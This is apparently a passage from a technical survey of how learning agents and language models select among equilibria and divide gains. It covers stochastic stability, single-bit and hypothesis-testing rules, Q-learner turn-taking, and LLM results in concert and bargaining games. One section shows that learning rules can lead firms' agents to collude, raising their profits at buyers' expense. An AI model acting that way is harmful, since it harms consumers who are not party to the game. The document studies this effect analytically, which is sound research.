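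If player 2's payoff at BB rises to 1.4, 41% of population 1 must make mistakes for play to leave BB, while mistakes by a third of population 2 are still enough to leave SS. BB is now the stable convention, and the product of the two players' payoffs is 5.6 at BB and 4 at SS. In any game with two equilibria where players get nothing when their actions don't match, the equilibrium with the larger product takes more mistakes to leave.

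With more than two conventions, different kinds of mistake lead to different bargaining solutions. Suppose again that mismatches pay nothing, and that a convention gives population i a payoff of x_i. An alternative that pays it y_i becomes attractive once a share

x_i / (x_i + y_i)

of the other population has switched to it. If people try alternatives blindly, the biggest threat to a convention is the alternative that gives one side its best possible payoff. The hardest convention to upset is then the one that gives both sides the largest possible share of their best payoff, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Young proved a result of this kind in 1998.

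People who experiment deliberately only try alternatives that would benefit them. The other side then has to accept slightly less than it has now, and its resistance depends on what proportion of its payoff it would lose. This leads to the Nash solution. Sung-Ha Hwang and colleagues showed in 2018 that deliberate experiments lead to the egalitarian solution instead if people make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, as in log-linear learning. The side with the lower payoff has less to lose by experimenting, so it upsets the convention more often.

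A shared coin can also become a convention. Suppose the populations in the running example have a third action, following a fair coin that both sides can see. If both follow it, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5). Half the time, someone who follows the coin still matches a partner who always chooses B. If a third of population 2 switches from the coin to B, members of population 1 average 8/3 whether they follow the coin or choose B, so they are willing to switch too. Leaving BB or SS also takes mistakes by a third of a population, so the three conventions are equally stable when all mistakes are equally likely.

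### Attitudes to risk

Designers can also change which convention is stable through the agents' attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let agents value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where E denotes the average. At β = 0 this is the ordinary average. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and makes agents risk-seeking, while a negative β makes them risk-averse.

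In the stag hunt, a single large population of risk-neutral agents settles on hunting hares if all mistakes are equally likely. With β above about 0.28, it settles on hunting the stag, which is better for everyone. Mohammadi and colleagues prove more generally that, in symmetric games of this kind, risk-seeking agents favour the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, and risk-averse agents favour the one whose action has the better worst case. Each agent considers only the worst that could happen to itself, so the risk-averse rule differs from the egalitarian criterion.

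In a bargaining problem, a risk-averse agent can lose its preferred equilibrium. If population 1 in the running example is risk-averse (β = −0.5) and population 2 is risk-neutral, play leaves SS only when 42% of population 2 make mistakes, but it still leaves BB when a third of population 1 do. SS, which population 2 prefers, is therefore stable. If β = 0.5 instead, mistakes by 21% of population 2 are enough to leave SS, so BB is stable. Nash's criterion likewise favours a player whose opponent is more risk-averse.

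Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a similar conflict with 100 agents in each population and equilibrium payoffs of (7, 5) and (4, 6). They ran 250 trials of 1,500 revisions for each combination of risk attitudes. As population 1 became more risk-seeking, more trials ended near its preferred equilibrium. According to the formulas, if population 2 is risk-neutral and both populations are large, the selected equilibrium changes when population 1's β is about −0.23.

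### Unanimous content selects the largest sum

The rules above select a criterion as a by-product of how agents make mistakes. In 2014 Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao published a rule designed to reach the largest sum. Each agent knows only its own actions and payoffs, and is either content or discontent. A discontent agent acts at random. It becomes content with probability

ε^(1 − r),

where r is its latest payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A content agent usually repeats its action and stays content as long as nothing changes.

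An outcome lasts only if all the agents are content with it. Each agent's probability of becoming content is a power of ε. The probability that they all become content together is the product of these probabilities, so the exponents add. The agents are therefore most likely to settle on the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs.

That outcome doesn't have to be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule selects mutual cooperation, although either agent's principal would gain by replacing its agent with one that defects. In 2012, Bary Pradelski and Young published a related rule. If the game has pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, this rule selects one with the largest total payoff. Both results assume that no group of agents is immune to what the others do.

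*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the idea to Markov games and other criteria by letting agents exchange one bit each. The agents explore in phases.

1. Each agent picks a strategy at random, which assigns one action to every state. It follows that strategy for the whole phase, apart from occasional random moves.
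2. From its own rewards, it estimates the value of this strategy and the most it could have earned against the others' play.
3. If it could have gained more than a set tolerance by deviating, it broadcasts 0, for "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts 1, for "content", with the probability given below, and 0 the rest of the time.
4. If every agent broadcasts 1, each gives a point to the strategy it has just played.

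After a fixed number of phases, each agent keeps the strategy with the most points. The probability in step 3 is

ξ^(C − g(x)),

where x is the agent's estimated payoff, ξ is a noise level between 0 and 1, g is an increasing function that the designer chooses, and C is at least as large as g(x) can be.

We use the two pure equilibria of the running example, with g(x) = x, a noise level of 0.1, and C equal to each player's highest payoff (4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2).

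| Probability of signalling "content" | BB (4, 1) | SS (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Player 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Both players are ten times as likely to be content together at BB as at SS, because the total payoff at BB is higher by 1. Mismatched choices never earn points, because each player could gain by deviating. After 400 phases, we would expect BB to have about ten points and SS about one.

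With g(x) = log x, the exponents add up to the logarithm of the product, so the rule selects the largest product. BB and SS tie here, but if player 2 got 1.4 at BB, unanimous content would be about 2.2 times more likely there than at SS. An agent can subtract its disagreement payoff before taking the logarithm, as long as the result is positive. The same method covers the rest of the alpha-fair family. At α = 2, for example, g(x) = −1/x, and unanimous content is about 1.8 times more likely at SS than at BB. No choice of g gives the minimum exactly, because the minimum isn't a sum of separate scores for each agent.

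These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The theorem of Kiremitci and colleagues assumes a single best pure equilibrium, so it doesn't cover the tie between BB and SS under the product. It also assumes that no outcome lies too close to the limit of an agent's tolerance and that each phase is long enough for accurate estimates. Finally, it requires the noise to be low enough that the best equilibrium collects more points than all the others combined, which means a level below 1/2 in the running example. Agents see only their own strategies, so without this condition they might combine parts of different equilibria.

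A designer can raise the tolerance to allow less stable outcomes that score better on the criterion. At a tolerance of zero, only exact equilibria can earn points. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so agents with a tolerance just above 2 can endorse cooperation and the sum version will select it.

### The least satisfied agent selects the best minimum

If a learning rule requires unanimity, the sum of the agents' payoffs matters, whereas if any one agent can upset an outcome, the lowest payoff matters most. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) uses the second approach to select the outcome with the highest minimum payoff in single-state games. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends this result to infinite-horizon Markov games in which agents may see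 only noisy signals of each other's actions.

Each agent holds a belief about how the others act in every state. Learning proceeds in epochs.

1. Each agent plays a nearly optimal response to its belief for the whole epoch, choosing better actions more often.
2. At the end, it may run a statistical test of whether its belief fits what it has observed.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability ξ^(f(V)), where V is its expected total reward and f is an increasing function with positive values.
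4. It works out a new response to its belief, and the next epoch begins.

An agent with a high value therefore rarely abandons a belief that fits. The following probabilities of exploring are for the pure equilibria of the running example, with f(V) = V and a noise level of 0.1.

| Probability of exploring after a passed test | BB (4, 1) | SS (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Player 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
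| Likeliest single departure | 0.1 | 0.01 |

One departure is enough to upset an equilibrium. If player 2 at BB starts to believe that player 1 will choose S, it switches to S. Player 1's belief that player 2 chooses B then fails its test, and so does player 2's new belief. Both players keep drawing new beliefs at random until their beliefs pass again, which may happen at any equilibrium. If BB and SS are equally likely to follow, the players spend about five sixths of their time at SS.

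The tree method explains why this works with any number of equilibria. The resistance to leaving an equilibrium equals its lowest f(V), and after that the agents can reach any other equilibrium without further resistance. The total for one equilibrium is the sum of the resistances to leaving all the others. This total is smallest for the equilibrium with the largest resistance to leaving, which is the one with the best minimum.

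These figures also illustrate the mechanism rather than apply the theorem exactly. Wang and Wu assume that values change smoothly with the others' strategies, that agents can reach every state from every other, and that agents can tell different strategies apart from their observations. Beliefs must come from a fine enough grid, responses must be close enough to optimal, and an agent must always have some belief available that would make everyone's test fail. The selected outcomes are then approximate equilibria, and the minimum is over the values agents expect given their beliefs, which may differ slightly from the values they actually receive.

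The tests must also be very reliable, because a mistaken rejection could upset an equilibrium that no agent wanted to leave. In the running example with noise of 0.1, the theorem's condition limits the error rate to about one in ten million. Each epoch must be long enough for the test to reach that accuracy.

This rule allows agents to randomise, which the single-bit rule does not. The third equilibrium in the running example pays (4/3, 2/3). The smaller of these payoffs is below the smaller payoff at either pure equilibrium, so the rule still selects SS. Unlike log-linear learning, the rule depends on the payoffs at the equilibrium and not on what an agent would lose by deviating, so raising player 1's mismatch payoff to 1.5 doesn't change the choice between BB and SS.

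### Noise as bargaining power

Both mechanisms depend on how each agent explores, so a principal can change the result by changing its own agent. Kiremitci and colleagues calculate what happens in the single-bit rule if agents use different noise levels ξ. An agent with a lower ξ signals "content" less readily, which has the same effect as giving its payoff more weight in the sum. In the running example, suppose player 1 uses ξ = 0.1. If player 2 uses 0.01, its payoff's weight doubles and the two equilibria tie. If player 2 uses 0.001, the weight triples and the rule selects SS.

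Player 2 could go further and never signal "content" at BB, so that only SS earns points. But player 1 could do the same at SS, and then no outcome would earn points. The players still have a bargaining problem, but it is now over which signalling rules to use instead of which concert to attend.

In Wang and Wu's rule, agents with a lower f explore more and get more. If player 1 uses f(V) = V/4 and player 2 keeps f(V) = V, the lowest value is 1 at BB and 0.5 at SS, so the rule selects BB. Dividing player 1's rewards by four changes the egalitarian criterion's choice in the same way. A designer can adjust f deliberately, for instance by dividing each agent's value by the best it could get, which turns the rule into a version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's. But a principal can also lower its agent's f to get a larger share. If every principal does this, the agents explore more often and settle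 less.

These rules avoid a central solver, but the agents still have to use compatible functions, keep to the same timetable of phases or epochs, and follow the rule even when a different one would serve their principals better.

### How long selection takes

Stochastic stability describes where agents spend their time in the long run, but they may take too long to get there for this to be useful. In Wang and Wu's rule, with ξ = 0.1, player 2 leaves BB after about ten tests on average. But in an endless version of the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, always playing BB is worth 10 to player 2 instead of 1, so player 2's chance of exploring after a passed test falls to one in ten billion. Using f(V) = V/10 restores the original speed, so the designer has to know the scale of the rewards in advance. More noise also speeds up the search, but agents then spend less of their time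 at the selected equilibrium.

Kiremitci and colleagues bound the regret over a finite time. The regret from exploring and from choosing the wrong strategy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but another term grows in proportion to time because the small random moves within each phase distort the agents' estimates.

The constants are large even in tiny games. With a noise level of 0.1 and a horizon of a million rounds, the formula requires at least about 350,000 exploration phases for the sum version of the running example, although a few hundred would usually be enough to reveal the tenfold difference between BB and SS.

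Their simulations used random games with three agents, three states and three actions for each agent. Each agent has 27 strategies in such a game, which makes 19,683 combinations. The agents explored for a million phases of 200 or 250 steps, and the researchers repeated this 50 times. Average welfare rose quickly at first and then approached the best attainable level, for both the sum and the product. The agents need no central solver, but they do something close to an exhaustive search, so adding states makes the search much harder. With ten states, two agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion combinations of strategies to sample from.

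In Markov games with a fixed number of steps, Zhang and colleagues have the agents apply a selection rule for one-shot games at every state and step, using their estimated future rewards as payoffs. This avoids a search over complete strategies. The long-run result has the same property as the one-shot rule's result. For instance, Pradelski and Young's rule leads to the largest total payoff among equilibria whose strategies depend only on the current state and step. The agents must observe each other's actions, and the conditions of the theorem for the one-shot rule must hold at every state.

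Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials of 10,000 updates on a two-step stag hunt, in which two agents got 3.75 each if they chose the stag both times and 1 each if they chose hares. Log-linear learning concentrated on hares, and Marden and colleagues' rule concentrated on the stag. Only the exploration rule differed. Both agents prefer the stag, so this experiment tests whether a rule can avoid a bad equilibrium but not how it divides gains. The theory also does not establish how fast learning converges, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

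A designer who can change the game can use ordinary learning rules instead of special exploration. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) add reports and payments so that the game has only one correlated equilibrium, which produces the outcome the designer wants. Ordinary regret-matching agents, which move towards actions they regret not having taken, can then settle only on that outcome. In simulated trade between a buyer and a seller, the agents reached the intended outcome without knowing each other's preferences. The method requires a designer who can impose payments, and it works only for goals that satisfy a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Under this condition, whenever the desired outcome changes from one situation to another, some agent's preferences must have changed in a way that would lead it to challenge the old outcome.

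### When fairness among sellers means collusion

Wang and Wu apply their rule to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each firm produces 4, neither can gain by changing its output alone. If each produces 3, the price and both profits are higher. The last column of the table gives buyers' surplus, which is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

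| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Collusion | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

In a single round, either firm would gain 2 by raising its output from 3 to 4. But if the firms remember the last two rounds, they can respond to any unexpected output by producing 4 each for two rounds. That costs the deviating firm 2 per round, so collusion is an equilibrium if the discount factor is above about 0.62. Competing in every round is an equilibrium too.

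Wang and Wu's rule selects the equilibrium in which the lowest-earning firm earns the most, so it favours collusion even though the firms are not told to maximise their joint profit. They prove that if firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately enough, suitable settings of the learning rule make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, meaning that the lowest profit of any firm is higher than the lowest profit under competition. If the firms are unequal, a large one could still earn less than it would by competing. If they have identical costs and earn equal profits under competition, their profits can come as close as desired to the most they could each earn by all producing the same amount, which in the example is the monopoly profit.

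Longer memory can make buyers worse off. Firms that remember more rounds can still use every strategy available with a shorter memory, so the highest achievable payoff for the worst-off firm can't fall and may rise. Only the firms benefit from this effect of having more options, which is usually reassuring under the egalitarian criterion.

The result requires all the firms to use this learning rule with the same function f and to have a model of the market. They must also learn in coordinated epochs and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. Rival firms that arranged all this would already be cooperating closely, so the result doesn't show that collusion is inevitable in real markets.

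The utilitarian and product criteria favour collusion too, since it gives the firms a larger sum of profits, 36 against 32, and a larger product. Buyers lose 14 while the two firms together gain 4, but the criteria leave out the buyers' loss because buyers aren't players in the game. If buyers are counted equally as a third party, the utilitarian criterion favours competition, which has a total of 64 against 54 under collusion. The egalitarian criterion still favours collusion, because the lowest of the three payoffs is 18 under collusion and 16 under competition.

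## What learned agents settle on when no criterion is built in

Designers often train agents without building in a criterion for choosing among equilibria. Researchers have studied which outcomes such agents reach, in systems ranging from simple learners with value tables to large language models. The results depend on starting conditions, how many agents want each outcome, which agent does not change its choice and, for language models, the wording of the prompt. Some outcomes match one of the three criteria, but that is little evidence that the agents follow it.

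### Simple learners and turn-taking

Taking turns is an easy way to share a prize that only one agent can have at a time. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested whether independent Q-learners, each with its own value table, learn to do this. In the Honey-Jar Game, n agents start a few steps from a jar, and at each step every agent either moves closer or stays put. The episode ends when any agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each of those arriving gets 100/n. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

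If every agent wins alone equally often, the sum, the minimum and the product of their long-run payoffs are all as large as they can be, so the three criteria don't conflict here. The only question is whether the agents coordinate.

A common measure of success is reward fairness, which is the lowest total payoff divided by the highest, leaving out agents that earned nothing. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that this hides failed turn-taking, and propose six alternation scores. Their main score looks at every run of n consecutive episodes and computes

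(f/t)² × s,

where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar, t is the total number of arrivals, and s is the average number of agents that stayed away, divided by n − 1. The final score is the average over all such runs. The table applies both measures to three agents over six episodes.

| Who reaches the jar | Payoffs of A, B and C | Reward fairness | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|---|
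| A, B, C, A, B, C | 200, 200, 200 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B, B, C, C | 200, 200, 200 | 1 | 0.44 |
| A and B, B and C, C and A, then the same again | 133, 133, 133 | 1 | 0.125 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | 300, 300, 0 | 1 | 0.44 |

Reward fairness is perfect in every row. In the second row the agents end up with equal rewards, but C has to wait four episodes for its first win and would have got nothing if the game had stopped early. In the third row they are equal because they keep colliding, and each loses a third of what it could have had. In the last row C never wins, but the fairness ratio leaves C out. The alternation score can also miss unfairness, since it is the same whether C gets 200 or nothing. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend reporting payoffs and alternation together.

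To make the scores easier to interpret, they compare each one with a group in which x of the n agents alternate perfectly and the rest never reach the jar. Such a group scores (x/n)², so n times the square root of a score gives the equivalent number of perfectly alternating agents. The learners in the table could see who had won the previous episode.

| Number of agents | Q-learners are equivalent to | Random players are equivalent to |
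|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.46 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 3.33 |

Ten trained agents thus coordinated about as well as 2.19 perfectly alternating ones, which is worse than moving at random. Reward fairness did not reflect this poor coordination, since it was 0.962 for five learners and as high as 0.993 in the best configuration tested.

The alternation score rose early in training and then fell as the agents explored less. Random moves spread the wins around, while trained agents settle into habits that favour some of them or make them collide. A learner that holds back in one episode may also wait many more for its own turn, so it is unlikely to connect the two events. Learners that saw only the agents' positions did even worse, with ten of them equivalent to 1.28 alternating agents. Every episode looks the same to them at the start, so once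 they stop learning and exploring, they can only repeat the same result.

These results come from one game and one setting of the learning parameters, so they don't show that Q-learners can never take turns. In the 2003 grid games, for instance, two plain Q-learners avoided repeated collisions, though their scores were unequal. But a more powerful learner didn't help in the Honey-Jar Game. With three agents, the version that used neural networks scored 0.126, while the version that used value tables scored 0.134 and random play scored 0.359.

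### Conventions among deep learners

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied how agents with different tastes arrive at a convention. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the value table, to train 24 agents, each with its own network, to harvest berries of five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can replant unripe berries in a different colour, and berries ripen faster when more of the field has the same colour. Everyone therefore eats more if one colour takes over, but each agent gets more reward if that colour is its favourite. With two groups and two colours, this is the concert game played out over time.

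When four groups of equal size competed, the agents kept replanting each other's berries and ate little. In a longer run, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group first planted its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group started planting red, the favourite of the largest group, even though less than half the population preferred it.

This looks like the utilitarian choice. If every agent eats one berry, a red field gives a total reward of 35, while the favourite colour of the next-largest group gives 29. Another experiment also suggests this. Köster and colleagues set a group of 16 against a group of 8 and raised the smaller group's reward for its favourite berry. When that reward was very high, the smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour. If all agents eat equally often, the sum of rewards favours the smaller group's colour once the raised reward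 exceeds 3, and the product favours it once the raised reward exceeds 4, while the minimum is 1 for both colours.

In these experiments, a bigger group has more members to plant its colour, and a bigger reward gives a learner a stronger incentive to plant. Both effects favour outcomes with a large total reward, even though no agent adds up rewards across the population.

If the field was entirely yellow at the start, agents left it yellow, even when all 24 of them preferred red. A red field would have doubled everyone's reward per berry, so all three criteria favour it. The agents didn't switch because a few red berries in a yellow field ripen slowly, which makes planting them unrewarding for any agent acting alone. Even when all the agents shared a favourite and the colours started evenly mixed, they stopped planting once about 58% of the berries were the same colour, because each preferred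 to eat while others planted.

An agent that doesn't learn can have an advantage over one that does. In the concert game, *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) matched several kinds of learning agent with one that played its best response and had no reason to change when it received no reward. That agent got its preferred equilibrium against every learner. In the running example, if player 1 always chooses B, player 2 learns to choose B too, because it gets 1 from B and nothing from S. The pair ends at BB, which has the largest sum. If player 2 always chooses S instead, the pair ends at SS, which has the largest minimum. An observer who saw only the results might call the first pair utilitarian and the second egalitarian, although the pairs differ only in which player never changed its choice.

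### Language models in the concert game

A prompt can explain a game's rules to a language model and list the previous rounds, so the model doesn't need to learn the game by trial and error. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, covering many kinds of two-player, two-action game. The models were GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They did well when self-interest was enough, and worse when they had to coordinate on something other than their own favourite.

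The researchers then examined a symmetric concert game, in which a match pays 10 to the player who prefers that concert and 7 to the other. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, but GPT-4 did not. Against a simple program that alternated between the concerts, it chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time.

| How GPT-4 plays against the alternating program | GPT-4's total | Program's total |
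|---|---|---|
| Always chooses its own favourite | 50 | 35 |
| Alternates in step | 85 | 85 |

GPT-4's inflexibility left both players worse off, so no criterion supports it. It might have worked against a partner that could learn, but the program GPT-4 played against never adapted.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. When they told it to predict first and then choose, it began alternating in round 5, and the match rate rose from 50% to 80%. In an experiment with 195 participants, those who played against the version given this prompt scored about 0.74 points more per round. GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers made other changes, such as relabelling the options or using a different cover story.

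Some newer models coordinate better than GPT-4. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in a repeated concert game, pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end, while GPT-4o reached a moderate level. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, remained mostly uncoordinated, so size alone doesn't ensure coordination.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, but these figures combine six games. Two are versions of the concert game, and one is matching pennies, where one player wins by not matching. These combined rates therefore don't show how often models coordinate when they disagree about the best outcome.

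Letting agents talk has mixed effects. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that results in the concert game varied widely with the model and the language of the prompt. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without communication. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found larger benefits in 19,200 repeated games of ten rounds played by four small models. In half of these games, the agents exchanged non-binding one-sentence messages before each round. The messages reduced the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised average payoffs in all four types of game.

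In Snowdrift, one of the games without messages, agents often earned equal payoffs without taking turns. The game resembles the crossing described earlier. Two players who both yield get 3 each, and two who both push ahead get nothing. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Pairs of agents running the model Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions in every round in 583 of 600 games. In 88% of those games, both agents yielded in one round and both pushed ahead in the next, so each averaged 1.5 per round. If one had yielded while the other pushed ahead, the same switching would have given each an average of 3.

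Stronger models can also make crowding worse. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three or four agents decided in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. Demand exceeded capacity 72.5% of the time with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Mori and Johnson compare this with agents that randomise to match capacity. With three such agents and one unit, each would request it with probability one third, and demand would exceed capacity in 25.9% of rounds.

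This is a demanding standard, because an agent that stays out gains a point only if the others overload the system, and otherwise loses one. With three agents and one unit, the equilibrium in which all the agents randomise in the same way has each of them flip a fair coin, which overloads the system half the time. The smaller models came close to that figure, while the larger ones did clearly worse.

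### How language models divide a gain

Some experiments ask language models to divide something directly. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens without consulting each other. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, so this bargaining problem has many solutions.

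Affonso found that Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% on average. If two agents each demand 41 of the 100 tokens, the split is even but 18 tokens are wasted. If each demands 32, 36 are wasted. All three criteria rank an even split of the full 100 above these outcomes. The low demands may reflect caution more than fairness, because an agent that is unsure of its partner's demand can protect itself by asking for less. The models' motive is also unclear in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, as a fair-minded proposer would, but a selfish proposer would do the same if it expected the other player to reject a low offer.

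Other dispositions varied much more between models. In ten games that test cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive versions, the share fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's Flash models. A principal that upgrades its agent may therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats its partners. Cooperative models didn't demand smaller shares, however, and average demands stayed between 32% and 51% when models played one another. The estimates for individual frontier models are rough, because each played every game only once against each opponent.

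*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer test, the Bargaining Table, to match language models with the recorded choices of students. Two players sit at a board with several discs. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player they both chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Every way of dividing the discs without a dispute is an equilibrium. The accompanying table gives average payoffs for two sizes of the model GPT-oss.

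| Model and instructions | Student | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, no special instructions | 18.8 | 28.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B, no special instructions | 32.0 | 28.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, told to be greedy | 31.5 | 27.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B, told to cooperate | 32.9 | 29.1 | 62.0 |

The larger model earned almost exactly as much as the smaller one, but its human partner earned 13 more than the smaller model's partner. The total, the lower of the two payoffs and their product all rose, so this improvement doesn't favour one criterion over another. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its payoff, since claiming a disc that its partner also wants reduces both players' payoffs. Having the models reason for longer made little difference.

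The larger model performed about as well as a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player without comparing payoffs. The program's rule works because people notice distance too, which makes the rule a focal point, a solution that stands out to both sides. It can divide the discs almost evenly or very unevenly, depending on where they happen to lie.

When models negotiate, their ability seems to affect how much they gain together. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied models bargaining with each other over supply contracts. More capable models realised more of the available gain and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. A larger total can still go mostly to one side, so these results don't show who benefits.

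An even split can also leave both agents worse off than another division would. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Agent 1 values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and agent 2 has the opposite values. Splitting each good in half looks fair and gives each agent 150, but each would get 200 if they both took all of the good they prefer. The proposal predicts that language models will tend towards the half-and-half split, which none of the three criteria would select.

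### Why an outcome doesn't reveal a criterion

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people and agents based on GPT-4o gained about the same amount from trade despite bargaining very differently. People insisted on fair exchanges, while the GPT-4o agents made concessions to get their offers accepted. An agent that concedes easily may reach even splits with a generous partner but very bad ones with a tough partner. An agent that follows the egalitarian criterion would refuse the bad splits if better terms were available.

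Many of the games in these experiments are also symmetric, which makes them a weak test of which criterion an agent uses. In the concert game that Akata and colleagues used, taking turns satisfies all three criteria, as the fair coin does in the symmetric game described earlier. Even perfect alternation would not show which criterion an agent was using, or whether it was just copying a common human habit. In an asymmetric game such as the running example, different criteria can at least lead to different choices.

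Researchers learn more by changing the payoffs and checking whether the agents respond as a criterion predicts. Akata and colleagues gradually changed which concert GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 switched to its new favourite and still didn't alternate between concerts, which suggests that its rule was to choose the option with the highest payoff for itself if both players matched. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that extra information in the prompt influences models' choices in such games relatively easily, so prompts need similar checks.

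The best changes alter what one explanation predicts but not what another predicts. In the running example, the two simple learners described earlier end at BB, the utilitarian choice, but switch to SS if player 2's rewards triple. The utilitarian choice also becomes SS, because the rewards now sum to 7 at BB and 8 at SS, so the learners still look utilitarian.

Suppose instead that player 1 gets 3 rather than 0 when it chooses S and player 2 chooses B, and the other original payoffs are unchanged. BB and SS are still equilibria, and BB still has the largest sum. But against a partner that chooses each concert half the time, player 1 now expects 2.5 from S and only 2 from B. Both learners move towards S from the start and end at SS, where the total is 4 instead of 5.

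## When agents built on different criteria meet

Suppose two principals each deploy an agent to play the running example. Player 1's agent follows the utilitarian criterion and always chooses B, because BB has the largest sum. Player 2's agent follows the egalitarian criterion and always chooses S, because SS gives the worst-off player the most. Each agent follows a defensible welfare function, but both get 0 in every round, an outcome neither function would select. Stastny and colleagues call this situation normative disagreement.

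This can also happen when the agents aren't selfish. If they swap criteria, player 1's agent chooses S, which is better for player 2, and player 2's agent chooses B, which is better for player 1, so both still get 0. An agent that follows the Nash criterion by alternating between the concerts matches either of the others only half the time.

Similar criteria can clash too. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if one side considers the Nash solution fair and the other prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they can fail to cooperate even if all payoffs are visible. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents divide a pie. One is risk-neutral, and the other's payoff is the square root of its share. The Nash criterion gives the risk-neutral agent 66.7% of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it 61.8%. If the risk-neutral agent demands its Nash share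 and the other demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, the demands add up to 104.9%. If incompatible demands leave both with nothing, this small excess is enough to make them lose the whole pie.

Agents can clash even when they follow the same criterion. In the running example, an egalitarian agent that measures gains from (0, 0) always chooses S, while one that measures them from the security values chooses B in two rounds out of nine. When paired, they average about 1.56 each instead of 2.

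### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested how learned agents cope with this problem. They compared self-play, in which agents play the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play agents from separate training runs. Cross-play is the better model of what happens when two companies build negotiating agents independently.

They used four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it collects but loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. The other two games, the running example played repeatedly and a variant of the Coin Game, are bargaining problems. In the variant, two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect one of them only by moving onto it together, which gives the largest total payoff but favours one agent. The other coin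 pays only the agent of its own colour. A pair that cares about equality will sometimes let the less favoured agent take its own coin.

The researchers trained agents with two methods. In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), each agent adjusts its policy while accounting for how the adjustment will change what its partner learns next. LOLA has no explicit welfare function. The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to minimise the partner's reward. The agent follows the cooperative policy and switches temporarily to the punishing one if its partner appears to defect.

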